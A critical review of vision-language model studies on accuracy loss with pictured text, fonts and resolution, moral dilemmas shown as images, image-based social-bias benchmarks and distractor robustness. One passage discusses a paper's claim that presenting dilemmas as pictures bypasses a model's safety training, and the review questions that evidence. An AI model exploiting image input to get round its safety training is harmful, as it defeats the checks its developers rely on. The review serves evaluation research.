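Sun and colleagues say models fail to solve problems they can read in an image because they skip the reasoning. Qwen3-VL-8B's replies averaged 618 characters when the problem was typed and 32 when it was shown as an image. Pixtral-12B's fell from 115 to 23. One GSM8K problem asks how fast a hiker must walk the rest of a 12-mile trail to average 4 miles per hour overall, after covering the first 6 miles in two hours. Qwen3-VL-8B worked out from the typed problem that she had one hour left for 6 miles and answered 6, but when shown the image it replied "12" with no working.

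The researchers sorted the errors by type. GPT-5.2 proposed labels for 1,000 errors and compared further errors with those labels, while a person approved or rejected every change. This continued until 50 errors in a row needed no new label. A person then grouped the labels into broader categories. In the final count of 4,195 errors, calculation mistakes made up 11.1% in text mode and 16.7% in image mode, and the share of formatting mistakes rose from 5.9% to 8.0%. The shares of factual errors and faulty reasoning hardly changed, and Sun and colleagues conclude that showing questions as images does not impair a model's knowledge or logic.

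That conclusion doesn't follow from shares of errors. Qwen3-VL-8B got 21.6% of the MMLU questions wrong in text mode and 29.0% in image mode. If factual errors made up 40% of the errors in both modes, they would have risen from 8.6% to 11.6% of all questions, an increase of about a third.

Short replies are also hard to classify. When a model writes only a wrong number, nobody can tell whether it misread the problem, chose the wrong method or made an arithmetic mistake. The instructions for classifying errors add to this difficulty by making misreading the question a category to use rarely. A person and GPT-5.2 chose the same category for 75% of a small sample, and the researchers acknowledge that factual and reasoning errors were the hardest to tell apart.

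A better test is to ask for reasoning in both modes and see whether the gap disappears. In *Same Content, Different Answers*, van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025) told 15 models to work step by step whether the question was typed or shown as an image. They also had each model transcribe every image, and the scores below cover only questions whose letters and digits the model transcribed perfectly. GSM-Symbolic is a variant of GSM8K.

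| Model | MMLU, typed → pictured | GSM-Symbolic, typed → pictured |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 89.3 → 87.8 | 95.1 → 94.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.1 → 85.1 | 95.6 → 94.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.4 → 77.0 | 91.4 → 89.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 72.6 → 72.9 | 84.4 → 82.1 |
| InternVL3-14B | 82.9 → 83.0 | 91.2 → 93.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 68.0 → 57.2 | 82.2 → 67.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 81.6 → 78.4 | 79.4 → 50.5 |

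Most of these models lost only a point or two on arithmetic when the problems were shown as images. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 84.4% on the typed problems, compared with 19.5% on similar problems from Sun and colleagues, whose prompt asked only for an answer. Much of the apparent weakness in arithmetic therefore comes from the prompt. But Gemma-3-4B and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite still lost 15 and 29 points, although they had transcribed the problems correctly and the prompt asked for reasoning. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini lost more on MMLU than on arithmetic, whereas we would expect the opposite if skipped calculations were the whole problem.

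van Sprang and colleagues also wrote new systems of equations, to rule out the possibility that typed questions are easier because models remember them from training. They conclude that models are inherently better with text. On these equations, though, only nine of the 15 models did better with typed questions than with pictures, and six did worse.

### Training on the model's own text-mode reasoning

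Sun and colleagues' remedy is self-distillation, or training a model on its own output. They gave a model typed training questions, kept the replies that ended in the right answer, and paired each reply with a picture of the same question. They then trained the model to write that reasoning when it saw the picture. The researchers used about 7,000 questions from GSM8K or MMLU, and each run took two or three hours on a single processor. They changed only the language model, not the image encoder.

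Training on GSM8K raised Qwen3-VL-8B's image-mode accuracy from 30.7% to 92.7%, compared with 94.1% in text mode. Including replies with wrong final answers in the training data made little difference, so working through a problem seems to matter more than having only correct examples. InternVL3-8B improved on MMLU even when trained only on school arithmetic, rising from 33.9% to 68.0% in image mode and from 59.8% to 75.2% in text mode. Arithmetic can't have taught it law or medicine, so it must have learned to set out its reasoning or to answer in the expected form.

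Training on MMLU narrowed the gap between Qwen3-VL-8B's scores on typed questions and questions shown as images from 7.4 points to 0.5, mostly because the model got worse at typed questions. Its image score rose only from 71.0% to 71.7%, so its text score must have dropped from 78.4% to about 72%. This contradicts the researchers' statement that all the models maintained or improved their performance on text.

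When Sun and colleagues trained only the image encoder on GSM8K, Qwen3-VL-8B reached 85.3% in image mode. This complicates the explanation, because if the tendency not to reason came entirely from the language model, changing how the image is encoded shouldn't overcome it so easily. The researchers acknowledge that their evidence doesn't separate the possible causes.

### Recognising words and using them

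*VLMs Read Aloud* (Shi, 2026) found a similar loss on questions that require looking up facts and sometimes connecting two or more of them. Shi gave models 300 questions about long documents, with only the passages needed to answer them. Each model answered from the typed passages, from a picture of them and from its own transcript of the picture. Shi counted a passage as recognised if a second transcript, made separately by the model, contained the correct answer word for word.

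With characters 15 pixels tall, Qwen3-VL-8B recognised the evidence for 84% of the questions. On those questions it scored 70.8% from the typed text, 66.4% from its own transcript and 55.7% from the picture. The gap between transcript and picture was 10.7 points (95% confidence interval 4.7 to 16.6). Most of the wrong answers were other names or facts from the same passage, so the model had read the passage but picked the wrong item from it.

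Larger models recognised more but were no better at using what they recognised. Between the 2- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, recognition rose from 62% to 88%, while the gap between typed and image questions stayed between 11 and 14 points. GPT-6.1 had a gap of only 3.6 points and Gemini 4 had none, but those two models answered just 90 questions.

Models that reason before answering had small gaps, and their reasoning usually quoted the passage. When Shi left the reasoning of Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking blank, its gap widened from 6.0 to 13.1 points. Giving the model its own transcript, written before it had seen the question, restored about two thirds of the benefit of reasoning. With a row of 200 dots in place of the transcript, to test whether extra length alone would help, the model scored 6.1 points lower. These results fit Sun and colleagues' finding that short replies are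 associated with wrong answers, but they suggest that reasoning helps partly by supplying the words of the question in typed form.

Evidence from a separate transcription program supports the same conclusion. Liu and colleagues ran the VISTA-Bench pictures through PaddleOCR-VL-1.5, which converts images of documents to text. On the 500 knowledge questions, InternVL3.5-8B scored 57.6% with the pictures, 68.8% with the program's transcripts and 71.2% with the original text. The transcripts therefore recovered about four fifths of the loss. Liu and colleagues suggest that the rest reflects a deeper difference between pictured and typed language, but the program's mistakes could account for it. An older program, Tesseract, made transcripts so poor that the model did much worse with them than with the pictures.

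### Separating the question from the figure

Many exam questions include a figure, so a photograph of the page contains both the words and the figure. *VMMU* (Dang, Vo and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 2,548 such questions in Vietnamese, each in two versions. Most came from the national school-leaving exam and the driving test. In the original version, the model receives one image of the whole question. In the separated version, it receives the question and options as typed text and the figure as a cropped image.

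All 11 models did better with the separated version, by 8.0 points on average. Claude Sonnet 4.0 rose from 50.6% to 64.4%, while Gemini 3 Pro, which reasons before answering, rose only from 86.3% to 87.9%. Poor reading doesn't explain which models gained most. Qwen2.5-VL-72B gained just 0.6 points, even though it got about 11% of the characters wrong in a transcription test on 210 of the questions, compared with about 4% for Sonnet 4.0.

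Dang and colleagues infer that text in an image distracts a model from the figure. But they both supplied the question as typed text and cropped the image to the figure, which removed everything around it and may have let the model see it at a larger size. Giving models the typed question with the whole page would show how much of the gain comes from the typed words. OpenAI's o3 produced the typed text for all the models, so the weaker ones also benefited from a stronger model's reading.

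### Font, size and resolution

Sun and colleagues showed their questions as images in four styles: an ordinary font, the same font in white on black, a typewriter-style font and imitation handwriting. Changing the style moved accuracy by up to 47 points, and accuracy was by far the lowest with handwriting. Van Sprang and colleagues, however, found that the font changed accuracy by less than 2 points for most models. They made ten images of each of 1,085 questions, nine combining three fonts with three resolutions and one coloured version.

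Sun and colleagues suggest that the two teams disagree because one measured accuracy and the other consistency, but this can't explain the disagreement. Van Sprang and colleagues do mainly measure consistency, the share of questions to which a model gives the same answer in every format, whether right or wrong. However, their result about fonts concerns accuracy. A font that lowers accuracy by 47 points must also change at least 47% of the answers, so it would reduce consistency too.

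The choice of questions is a better explanation. Van Sprang and colleagues generally analyse only questions that a model has transcribed perfectly, which excludes any that the font makes it misread. Their most difficult font was cursive, but they had checked that it was legible even at the lowest resolution. The 47-point change is also the largest for any model on any test, while van Sprang and colleagues describe the typical effect on questions like MMLU's. VISTA-Bench's results fall in between. A brush-script font lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's MMLU score from 68.5% to 64.5%. Ordinary fonts made hardly any difference, so fonts seem to matter mainly when they are hard to read.

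Small text hurts performance in the same way. Claude Haiku 4.5 transcribed 94.3% of van Sprang and colleagues' images perfectly at 200 dots per inch, but only 57.4% at 50. Most of the models Sun and colleagues tested kept their accuracy at half the original resolution but lost it rapidly below that. Larger text helped only up to a point in the preliminary tests for VISTA-Bench. Accuracy was highest at 32 to 48 points and levelled off or fell slightly at 64, where long lines wrapped more often.

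Shi's results suggest that a model needs larger letters to use text than to recognise it. Qwen3-VL-8B recognised almost as much text at 15 pixels as at larger sizes, but its answers from the image became as accurate as those from its own transcript only at about 24 pixels. Oddly, most of van Sprang and colleagues' models were more accurate with red or yellow text than with black.

### When pictures of text cost little

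An image of text can use fewer tokens than the text itself, which is one reason to accept some loss of accuracy. In *Text or Pixels?* (2025), Li, Lan and Zhou showed that giving models long passages as images can halve the number of tokens without reducing accuracy. Van Sprang and colleagues found that, for short questions at the lowest resolution, Qwen2.5-VL-32B used an average of 104 visual tokens per question, compared with 142 for the typed text, and was 1.8 points more accurate with the images.

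Showing a question as an image doesn't always save tokens or computation. InternVL3-14B used about 1,600 visual tokens for questions that take up 160 tokens as text. With Sun and colleagues' fixed canvas, most of the open models needed two to four times as much computation to take in an MMLU question as they did for the typed version, and Pixtral-12B needed nearly 13 times as much. A short question leaves most of the canvas blank, so the saving depends on filling the image with text.

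### What to report with an image-mode score

A benchmark should report the font, the colours and the height of the letters in pixels after the model has resized the image. Gemma 3's encoder works on images 896 pixels wide, so if it shrinks a canvas 1280 pixels wide to fit, letters 20 pixels wide become 14, while a model that accepts the full canvas receives them at 20. Reporting the number of visual tokens per question would also help readers judge how legible the text is and how much compute it takes.

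Readers need to see the full prompts as well as the image, so they know which words are typed and which are drawn in it, whether the prompt asks for reasoning in both modes, and how long a reply may be. Replies with no usable answer should have their own column, because counting them as wrong makes a formatting error look like a failure to read the image.

Designers should also report the model's score when it answers the same questions from its own transcripts of the images. Suppose a model scores 80% on typed questions, 65% on images and 79% on its transcripts. It reads the images well, so a prompt that makes it write the question out will probably help more than better fonts. If it also scores 65% on the transcripts, the letters may be too small, or the transcripts may lose something that the original text preserved, such as the layout of a formula. Comparing the transcripts with the original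 text would show which.

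## Moral dilemmas given as text, as a caption and as a picture

Moral dilemmas have no answer key, so testers can measure whether a model's choices change when a dilemma is shown as a picture instead of text, but not the model's accuracy. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested six models this way in *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*. Several models gave much less weight to the number of lives at stake when the dilemma was in a picture than when it was typed. The researchers attribute this to visual distraction, but the picture also contained the words of the dilemma, so difficulty in using text from an image could explain much of the change.

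### The dilemmas and the three modes

The benchmark, the Moral Dilemma Simulation, is a program that generates dilemmas, and the researchers used it to make 84,240 samples from 23 scenarios. One is the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill some people unless somebody diverts it towards others. In other scenarios, two values conflict, such as keeping a promise to a friend and getting help for him. Every sample ends with a yes-or-no question about whether to act.

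Each picture is a scene in the style of a simple video game, with the dilemma printed in it and small icons beside the characters it mentions. The models answered in three modes:

- Text mode: the model receives the typed dilemma.
- Caption mode: the model first describes the picture and separately transcribes its text. The researchers then give it both as typed text, without the picture.
- Image mode: the model receives the picture. Only the instruction to answer yes or no is typed.

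Caption mode is there because a picture adds details that the typed dilemma lacks, such as the surroundings. If a model's choices change between text and image mode, either those details or the picture itself could be responsible. Caption mode splits the change in two:

image − text = (caption − text) + (image − caption).

The first bracket measures the effect of the added detail, and the second measures the effect of receiving a picture. They do not fully separate the two effects, because the prompt for the description also includes instructions to state the consequences and the moral conflict. A model in caption mode has therefore done some analysis before it decides, unlike in image mode.

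### Lives saved against lives lost

The clearest test varies only the ratio of lives saved to lives lost. In nine scenarios, the researchers changed this ratio in seven steps, from 1:10 to 10:1, and kept the characters' other features neutral. They report each model's probability of acting. The models always gave their most probable answer, so that probability is presumably the share of dilemmas in which they answered yes.

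In text mode, LLaMA-3.2-90B's probability of acting rose from about 0.1 at 1:10 to 0.6 at 10:1. In image mode it stayed between 0.30 and 0.35 at every ratio, so the model agreed to sacrifice ten lives for one about as often as one for ten. This pattern is hard to defend, even though there is no agreed answer to these dilemmas. Someone who counts lives would act at 10:1 but not at 1:10, and someone who rejects all killing would never act.

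LLaVA-v1.6-34B's probability of acting rose from near 0.1 in text mode to near 1.0 in image mode, whatever the ratio. Yang and colleagues conclude that the picture bypasses the model's safety training entirely, but they chose this model because it had little safety training. Their appendix also shows that the picture changed the model's usual answer from no to yes but didn't cause its insensitivity to the number of lives, since that sensitivity was close to zero in all three modes.

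The researchers measured each model's sensitivity as the slope of a straight line fitted to its probability of acting as the balance of lives improved. In image mode, the slope fell sharply for Qwen3-VL-8B and GPT-4o-mini but stayed high for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Qwen3-VL-32B changed less than the 8-billion-parameter version, but this single comparison is only slight evidence that size helps. All six models tested are now old.

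(The appendix labels some examples the wrong way round. It gives 10:1 for a policy that might prevent 7 deaths and cause 70. The text-mode results rise in the expected direction, so the slip probably affects only the labels.)

### Harm, self-interest and loyalty

A larger set of 71,895 samples keeps the numbers equal and varies one other feature at a time, such as whether the harm is a means of saving others or only a side effect, or whether the decision-maker benefits from acting. A regression then estimates how much each feature changes the log-odds that the model acts. A negative value means the feature makes acting less likely.

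| Model and feature | Text | Caption | Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-90B, harm as a means | −0.42 | −0.24 | +0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini, harm as a means | not significant | −0.02 | +0.15 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-34B, benefit to the decision-maker | −0.17 | −0.05 | +0.46 |

For LLaMA-3.2-90B, the added detail accounts for 0.18 of the total change of 0.48, and receiving the picture accounts for the other 0.30. If the regression codes each feature as 0 or 1, a value of −0.42 would lower a 50% chance of acting to about 40%, and +0.06 would raise it to about 51%. So in image mode, using one person as a means of saving others barely changed how likely LLaMA was to act.

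LLaVA's shift of +0.46 for self-benefit may be only a small turn towards selfishness, because its effect depends on how often the model already acts. By the same calculation, the shift would raise a 50% chance of acting to 61%, but would add less than 2 points to a 95% chance. LLaVA may be closer to the second case, since it acted in nearly every dilemma in the numbers test. The two Qwen models changed in a similar direction, while Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured its own gain more than the others did in all three modes.

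The results on loyalty are less consistent. The paper's opening figure describes models that put self-interest before loyalty to friends. Yet when dilemmas set loyalty, care, fairness, authority and purity against one another, most models shifted towards care and loyalty in caption and image modes. LLaVA mostly stopped favouring authority and purity in image mode, and LLaMA's preferences weakened overall. The researchers plot these preferences without giving the numbers.

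A tendency to answer yes could also be mistaken for a moral preference. One question is whether to swear an oath out of loyalty to the country, against one's beliefs, so "yes" counts for loyalty. Another is whether to call a self-harming friend's parents despite a promise, so "yes" counts for care over loyalty. A model that always answers yes would appear to have values that depend on how the questions are worded. Asking each question a second time, reworded so that yes and no swap meanings, would remove the problem.

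### Preferences between social groups

In text mode, the models strongly preferred saving humans to saving animals, with a value of about 0.9 on a scale where zero means no preference. They also favoured the young over the old, civilians over criminals, women over men, and the poor over the rich. In image mode, nearly all these preferences fell towards zero. (The paper later gives the preference for humans as below 0.5 "in text", presumably a slip for image mode.)

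Yang and colleagues describe this as a collapse of social values. Losing the preference for a human over a sheep is alarming, but many people would want a model to give equal weight to men and women, or to rich and poor, so a value near zero is not always a failure. It also may not reflect equal concern. If each group appears equally often on either side of the choice, a model that always says yes will save both equally often without considering who they are.

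A third experiment seems to contradict this result. The researchers varied the number of people in the trolley problem and their race, gender and profession, producing 10,240 samples. They then trained a program to predict each model's decisions and calculated how much each feature contributed to the predictions. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the contribution of the numbers fell from about 22% in caption mode to under 5% in image mode, while the contribution of the characters' features rose from 58% to 95%. The researchers conclude that pictures amplify demographic bias.

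These figures are shares of a total, so they don't show whether bias grew, shrank or stayed the same in image mode. Suppose that in caption mode the characters' features have an influence of 58 units and everything else has 42. If the characters' influence stays at 58 in image mode and everything else falls to 3, the characters' share rises to 95%. The share would also reach 95% if the characters' influence halved to 29 and everything else fell to 1.5. The experiment is still good evidence that the numbers mattered relatively less in image mode.

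### Reading the dilemma or seeing the scene

Moving from caption mode to image mode changes two things at once. The model sees the scene, and it has to take the words of the dilemma from an image. Taking the words from an image can lower performance even when there is no scene, as Shi found with pictures of plain text. (Shorter written reasoning, which Sun and colleagues linked to some of their losses, is unlikely to matter here, because the instruction in every mode is to answer only yes or no.)

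The results on social groups also suggest that the effect comes from reading the words in the image. The icons show a character's species, gender and profession, but not wealth, fitness or education, which appear only in the printed words. If preferences based on those three features also fell in image mode, the look of the characters cannot have directly caused that fall.

Two more conditions would help to separate the explanations. One would print the dilemma on a blank background, and the other would pair the typed dilemma with the scene after removing the scene's text. Testing whether an irrelevant image distracts a model would need a third condition that pairs the typed dilemma with an unrelated scene, because the scenes in the existing pictures match their dilemmas and are therefore relevant.

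Yang and colleagues address the concern that models might misread the text in the images by reporting that every model's transcriptions were more than 95% similar to the original. Their appendix contradicts this, giving figures of 67.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 84.4% for LLaMA-3.2-90B on the trolley samples, with refusals to transcribe counted as failures. When a model refused, the researchers gave it the original text in caption mode, which is another reason that mode is easier than image mode.

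A transcription can be very similar to the original text and still contain a serious mistake. In the policy dilemma that might cause 70 deaths, reading "70" as "7" changes one character in more than 300, so the transcription would still be over 99% similar. Better evidence that the models read the numbers correctly is that they generally remained sensitive to them in caption mode, which they could not have done if they had regularly misread them. But this shows only that they can read the numbers when told to transcribe the text, and they may not use them when answering directly from the picture.

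The researchers explain their results with a psychological theory that distinguishes fast, intuitive thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. On this view, pictures trigger something like intuition in the models, while text triggers something like deliberation. The experiments record only answers to yes-or-no questions, so this explanation is an analogy, not an observed mechanism.

The analogy is also awkward. In the psychological research the paper cites, intuition makes people more reluctant to harm someone for the greater good, and deliberation makes them more willing. Pictures made LLaVA act almost every time and removed LLaMA's reluctance to use harm as a means. The reduced attention to numbers fits the theory, but the greater willingness to harm is the opposite of what it predicts.

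The evidence that pictures bypass safety filters is also weak. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused only about 1% of the typed dilemmas in the larger set and 0.5% of the pictures, although the researchers cite its "high refusal rate" on text. These refusals are too rare to account for large shifts in choices, and Gemini's sensitivity to numbers declined the least of any model's.

### Social-bias questions with a right answer

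Some questions about people do have a right answer. BBQ, which Parrish and colleagues released in 2022, contains more than 58,000 questions about social stereotypes. In one, a man and a woman were both late for a board meeting, and the question is which of them was the secretary. The text gives no way to tell, so the correct option is "unknown", and adding a photograph of a man and a woman should not change that.

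Several teams have made image versions of BBQ. Narnaware, Vayani and colleagues (2025) objected in *SB-Bench* that existing tests of bias in these models often relied on synthetic images. But it is harder to find real photographs of two people who differ in only one respect. Rezaei, Asgary and Jalili Sabet (2026) chose synthetic images for *Melange* because they allow better control. They generated each person separately, matched the pair on age, gender and race unless the question was about one of these, and placed both in a suitable scene. People checked the results. The benchmark has 12,640 questions with ten images each, covering age, gender, appearance, wealth, race, religion and disability.

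Rezaei and colleagues tested 23 open models in three settings. The first is the original text, which names the two groups. The second has only the image and the question, with the options "left", "right" and "unknown". The third adds a neutral description of the situation. The table gives the percentage of "unknown" answers for some of the models. "Unknown" is always the correct answer.

| Model | Text | Image | Image and description |
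|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 47.7 | 6.6 | 5.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.9 | 65.7 | 64.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 95.0 | 85.2 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 93.8 | 80.0 | 84.6 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 95.6 | 54.2 | 56.4 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 85.2 | 56.8 | 67.5 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 90.9 | 38.4 | 52.5 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 91.2 | 80.6 | 86.0 |

All 23 models chose "unknown" less often with the image, by an average of 29.1 points. The drop ranged from 9.8 points for Qwen2.5-VL-72B to 52.5 for InternVL3.5-38B, so neither size nor a high text score guarantees that a model will still choose "unknown" when given an image. The neutral description recovered only 4.7 points on average, which suggests that the missing story was not the main cause of the drop.

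Seven of the models also had to identify the person with the relevant characteristic, such as the one who looked wealthier. They were right 90.5% to 93.1% of the time. LLaVA-OneVision-7B was right 92.6% of the time, almost the same as Qwen2.5-VL-72B, although it hardly ever answered "unknown" on the bias questions. The models could identify the difference between the two people, and the weaker ones chose a person based on it.

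When the models did choose a person, they made the stereotypical choice 85.3% of the time with text and 72.5% with images. As a rough estimate from these averages and the shares of "unknown" answers, stereotypical answers rose from about 18% of all answers with text to 36% with images, and answers against the stereotype rose from about 3% to 14%. Over a third of the additional choices therefore went against the stereotype, which suggests that part of the increase in stereotypical answers is due to a general readiness to guess.

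The comparison with text probably exaggerates the effect of the image. BBQ has been public for years, so models may have learned its questions. Phrases such as "a man and a woman", which are absent from the image versions, can also indicate that a question tests for bias. The images may contain unintended clues, since the researchers did not control facial expressions or clothing colour.

In *Fairness Failure Modes of Multimodal LLMs*, Chen, Cai and colleagues replaced the names of groups in ambiguous questions with "the person on the left" and "the person on the right". They then compared generated photorealistic images with blank ones, using the same text for both, and most of the 28 models they tested gave fewer fair answers when the people were visible. This is a closer comparison, but a blank image makes "unknown" an unusually easy answer to a question about who "in the image" did something.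 The models' overall scores on generated images correlated at 0.98 with their scores on real photographs, so using synthetic images seems to have little effect on how the models rank.

Even an irrelevant picture may encourage a model to commit to an answer. Adding images, even irrelevant ones, generally made models perform worse on the bias questions of *CSR-Bench* (2026). The researchers suggest that the images give a false impression of extra evidence. A few models, such as InternVL3, stayed about the same or became slightly more cautious.

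A model can also score well on ambiguous questions by answering "unknown" to everything. *Melange* cannot detect this because all its questions are ambiguous. Chen and colleagues added questions whose text supplies the missing evidence, such as that the woman wants to study physics and the man wants to give up science. The model then has to use the image to tell which person is which. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

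| Model | Ambiguous, image only | Ambiguous, image and text | Text supplies the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.7 | 99.4 | 24.5 |
| GPT-5 | 98.0 | 99.5 | 38.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.8 | 94.2 | 85.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50.1 | 67.4 | 90.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 85.1 | 90.6 | 91.0 |

GPT-4o scored below chance (33.3%) when the text supplied the evidence, because it kept answering "unknown". Its combined score across the three kinds of question was 70% for gender and 75% for age, but only 25% for race and 27% for religion. It may have declined to infer race or religion from an image, whatever the question. If so, its near-perfect score on the ambiguous questions is weak evidence that it would resist a stereotype.

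## Distracting images and objects, and whether step-by-step reasoning helps

Three benchmarks give mixed results on whether reasoning at length before answering helps a model ignore an irrelevant picture. Reasoning models handled unrelated pictures and text about as well as the ordinary model they derive from, but they lost more accuracy when the picture contained true, plausible notes that were irrelevant to the question.

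### Unrelated pictures and hints added to ScienceQA

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On the robustness of multimodal language model towards distractions*, built I-ScienceQA from the school science questions of ScienceQA. It has four conditions, with about 2,000 questions in each:

- Added image: a question without a picture receives a generated one, such as a landscape or abstract art.
- Inserted image: a stock photograph appears beside the question's own picture. For 100 questions, the researchers also had an image program paint an object, such as a pet, into a blank area.
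- Added hint: GPT-3.5 writes a distracting hint for a question that has none.
- Inserted hint: GPT-3.5 adds distracting text to a useful hint.

One question asks whether a pictured object is scratchy or shiny, and the distraction is a sentence claiming that the Earth is flat.

The researchers masked the main object in a picture before painting anything else into it, so that the edit could not cover that object. They report no other check that the right answers stayed the same, and the manual review they describe was for harmful content. The hints are the main concern, because some were meant to contradict the question or mislead the model.

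The table gives accuracy in per cent without and with the distraction, for nine of the models in the later AAAI version.

| Model | Added image | Inserted image | Added hint | Inserted hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 63.3 → 63.3 | 63.8 → 63.3 | 60.8 → 54.5 | 72.5 → 64.2 |
| LLaVA-34B | 88.1 → 87.5 | 81.6 → 79.5 | 84.7 → 82.7 | 85.5 → 83.0 |
| InternVL2-2B | 91.4 → 86.8 | 93.5 → 90.2 | 91.4 → 82.4 | 93.7 → 91.5 |
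| InternVL2-8B | 95.5 → 94.5 | 96.9 → 94.2 | 94.8 → 93.6 | 97.6 → 95.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.5 → 93.0 | 80.7 → 78.6 | 89.5 → 87.5 | 86.0 → 84.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 85.2 → 82.9 | 78.2 → 84.8 | 85.9 → 79.0 | 87.2 → 84.1 |
| MM-Eureka-7B (reasoning) | 89.2 → 88.1 | 81.9 → 88.5 | 87.0 → 80.4 | 90.2 → 88.5 |
| VL-Rethinker-7B (reasoning) | 87.7 → 88.0 | 82.8 → 88.9 | 88.1 → 82.3 | 90.3 → 89.1 |
| "GPT-4o mini" | 98.2 → 98.8 | 94.2 → 95.2 | 96.9 → 96.5 | 98.0 → 96.1 |

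Liu and colleagues conclude that text distracts models more than images do. Across the 15 models with complete results, adding a hint lowered accuracy by an average of 5.1 points, and adding an image lowered it by 1.5. But most of the images were neutral while many of the hints were misleading, and each condition used different questions. Seven of the 15 models lost more accuracy to the image than to the hint. Images also distracted more than text on RealWorldQA, a test about everyday scenes, where Qwen2-VL's accuracy fell from 67.2% to 62.1% with extra text and to 57.0% with an unrelated image. Which input distracts more depends on the questions, as it did in MoGround.

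Two results suggest problems with the set-up. Both sizes of Qwen2-VL scored exactly the same on 2,000 questions with and without an added image. Their scores also didn't change when a picture was added to questions that already had a distracting hint. Liu and colleagues infer that the hint alone had lowered the scores. A simpler explanation is that the models never received the pictures, which is more plausible because unrelated photographs did affect Qwen2-VL-2B in Cai and colleagues' MMLU test.

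It is also odd that an inserted photograph raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and of the two reasoning models derived from it, by more than 6 points. Joining two pictures may resize the original before the model receives it, so this condition may measure more than distraction.

### From the preprint to the AAAI version

The version that Liu and colleagues published at the AAAI conference in March 2026 has two more authors and a new title that mentions reasoning. It keeps the accuracy figures from the preprint's main table. It adds Qwen2.5-VL-7B, three models described as reasoning models, an analysis of their written reasoning, a fine-tuning experiment and the RealWorldQA test.

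The abstract's example of a robust model also changed, from InternVL2 to "GPT-o4 mini". InternVL2 was a doubtful example because its training data included ScienceQA, according to both versions. It is unclear which model replaced it, because the table lists "GPT-4o mini", a different OpenAI model from o4-mini. Only o4-mini reasons before answering. The model was probably o4-mini, because the paper cites the o4-mini announcement and the model scored well above the full GPT-4o.

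The new analysis of reasoning contradicts the accuracy table. According to the analysis, when VL-Rethinker received an added hint, 89.67% of its answers stayed right and 2.87% went from right to wrong. But in the table, its accuracy with hints was 82.3%, so no more than 82.3% of its answers can have stayed right. Its accuracy also fell by 5.75 points, so at least 5.75% of its answers must have gone from right to wrong. Either the two sets of figures come from different data, or one of them is mistaken.

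Leaving aside the strange gains with inserted photographs, the accuracy table shows that MM-Eureka and VL-Rethinker lost 0.3 to 2.6 points less accuracy than Qwen2.5-VL-7B in the other three conditions. Reasoning training did not make them easier to distract here, and it may have helped slightly.

### Extra objects in the picture

Bae, Ok and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models*, studied how the number and meaning of distracting objects affect a model's reasoning. Their dataset, Idis, has a perception part and a mathematics part.

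The perception part starts from 4,050 photographs, each showing one main object from one of nine classes, such as bird, fish or vehicle. Google's image editor Gemini 2.5 Flash Image added one to four objects to each photograph. An aligned object suggests the right class, like a birdcage near a bird. A conflicting object suggests another class, like a birdcage near a vehicle. An irrelevant object, such as an umbrella, suggests none of the classes.

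The mathematics part has 3,152 problems with diagrams. The researchers placed extra figures on a blank area to the right of each diagram, which left the original intact. In a separate condition, Claude Sonnet 4.5 added unnecessary facts about angles or lengths to the typed question.

People inspected the edited photographs and had 367 of 48,600 regenerated for problems such as the new object hiding the original one. For the typed sentences, Sonnet was prompted to solve the altered problem and make sure the answer had not changed. The paper gives no rejection rate for these sentences.

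One item asks for the category of "the main object in the image". The photograph shows a ray, so the right answer is "fish". Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking answered correctly until the editor added a tyre, then chose "vehicle" because the tyre was more prominent. An edit can keep the original object but make another one the main object, so some of the lost accuracy may come from a change in what the question refers to rather than from distraction. The mathematics part avoids this problem because its questions specify what to calculate.

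Bae and colleagues tested four open reasoning models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In the photographs, conflicting objects reduced accuracy the most, while aligned objects reduced it little or not at all. In the mathematics problems, tables reduced accuracy the most, although the researchers had classed them as irrelevant. They suggest that tables confuse the models because they are so unlike the usual geometry figures. Adding a second extra figure reduced accuracy only slightly further.

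Larger objects also reduced accuracy more. The researchers pasted cut-out objects into photographs at three sizes. From the smallest size to the largest, accuracy fell from 96.1% to 94.0% for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking and from 92.9% to 88.3% for R1-OneVision. The larger objects may have distracted the models, but a large enough object could also reasonably count as the main object in the photograph.

### Reasoning length with pictures and with text

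Bae and colleagues sampled five answers to each question, ranked them from shortest to longest reasoning, and calculated the accuracy at each rank. Each rank includes every question, so harder questions are not overrepresented among the longer answers. Accuracy was generally lower when the reasoning was longer. Extra objects lowered accuracy at every length but did not make the reasoning longer. In a larger sample from Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, the reasoning averaged 397 tokens with one added object and 361 with four.

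The comparison between no object and one object is less reliable because the original photographs were 224 pixels wide and the edited ones were 1,024. In the researchers' own test of image size, larger images made the reasoning shorter and, up to a width of about 1,024 pixels, more accurate. The larger size could therefore hide an increase in reasoning length, and some of the lost accuracy, when the first object is added.

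Typed distractions had a different effect. When the mathematics problems contained four distracting sentences instead of one, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's reasoning grew from 2,558 to 3,181 words. Sentences in the reasoning that mentioned a distraction accounted for 89% of the growth. The model mentioned a typed distraction in at least about 95% of its answers, but an added figure in only about a quarter of them.

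Bae and colleagues suggest that typed text remains available throughout the reasoning, so the model keeps restating and re-examining it but seems to read a picture only once. The attention weights fit this explanation, but information can also spread between tokens in ways these weights do not show.

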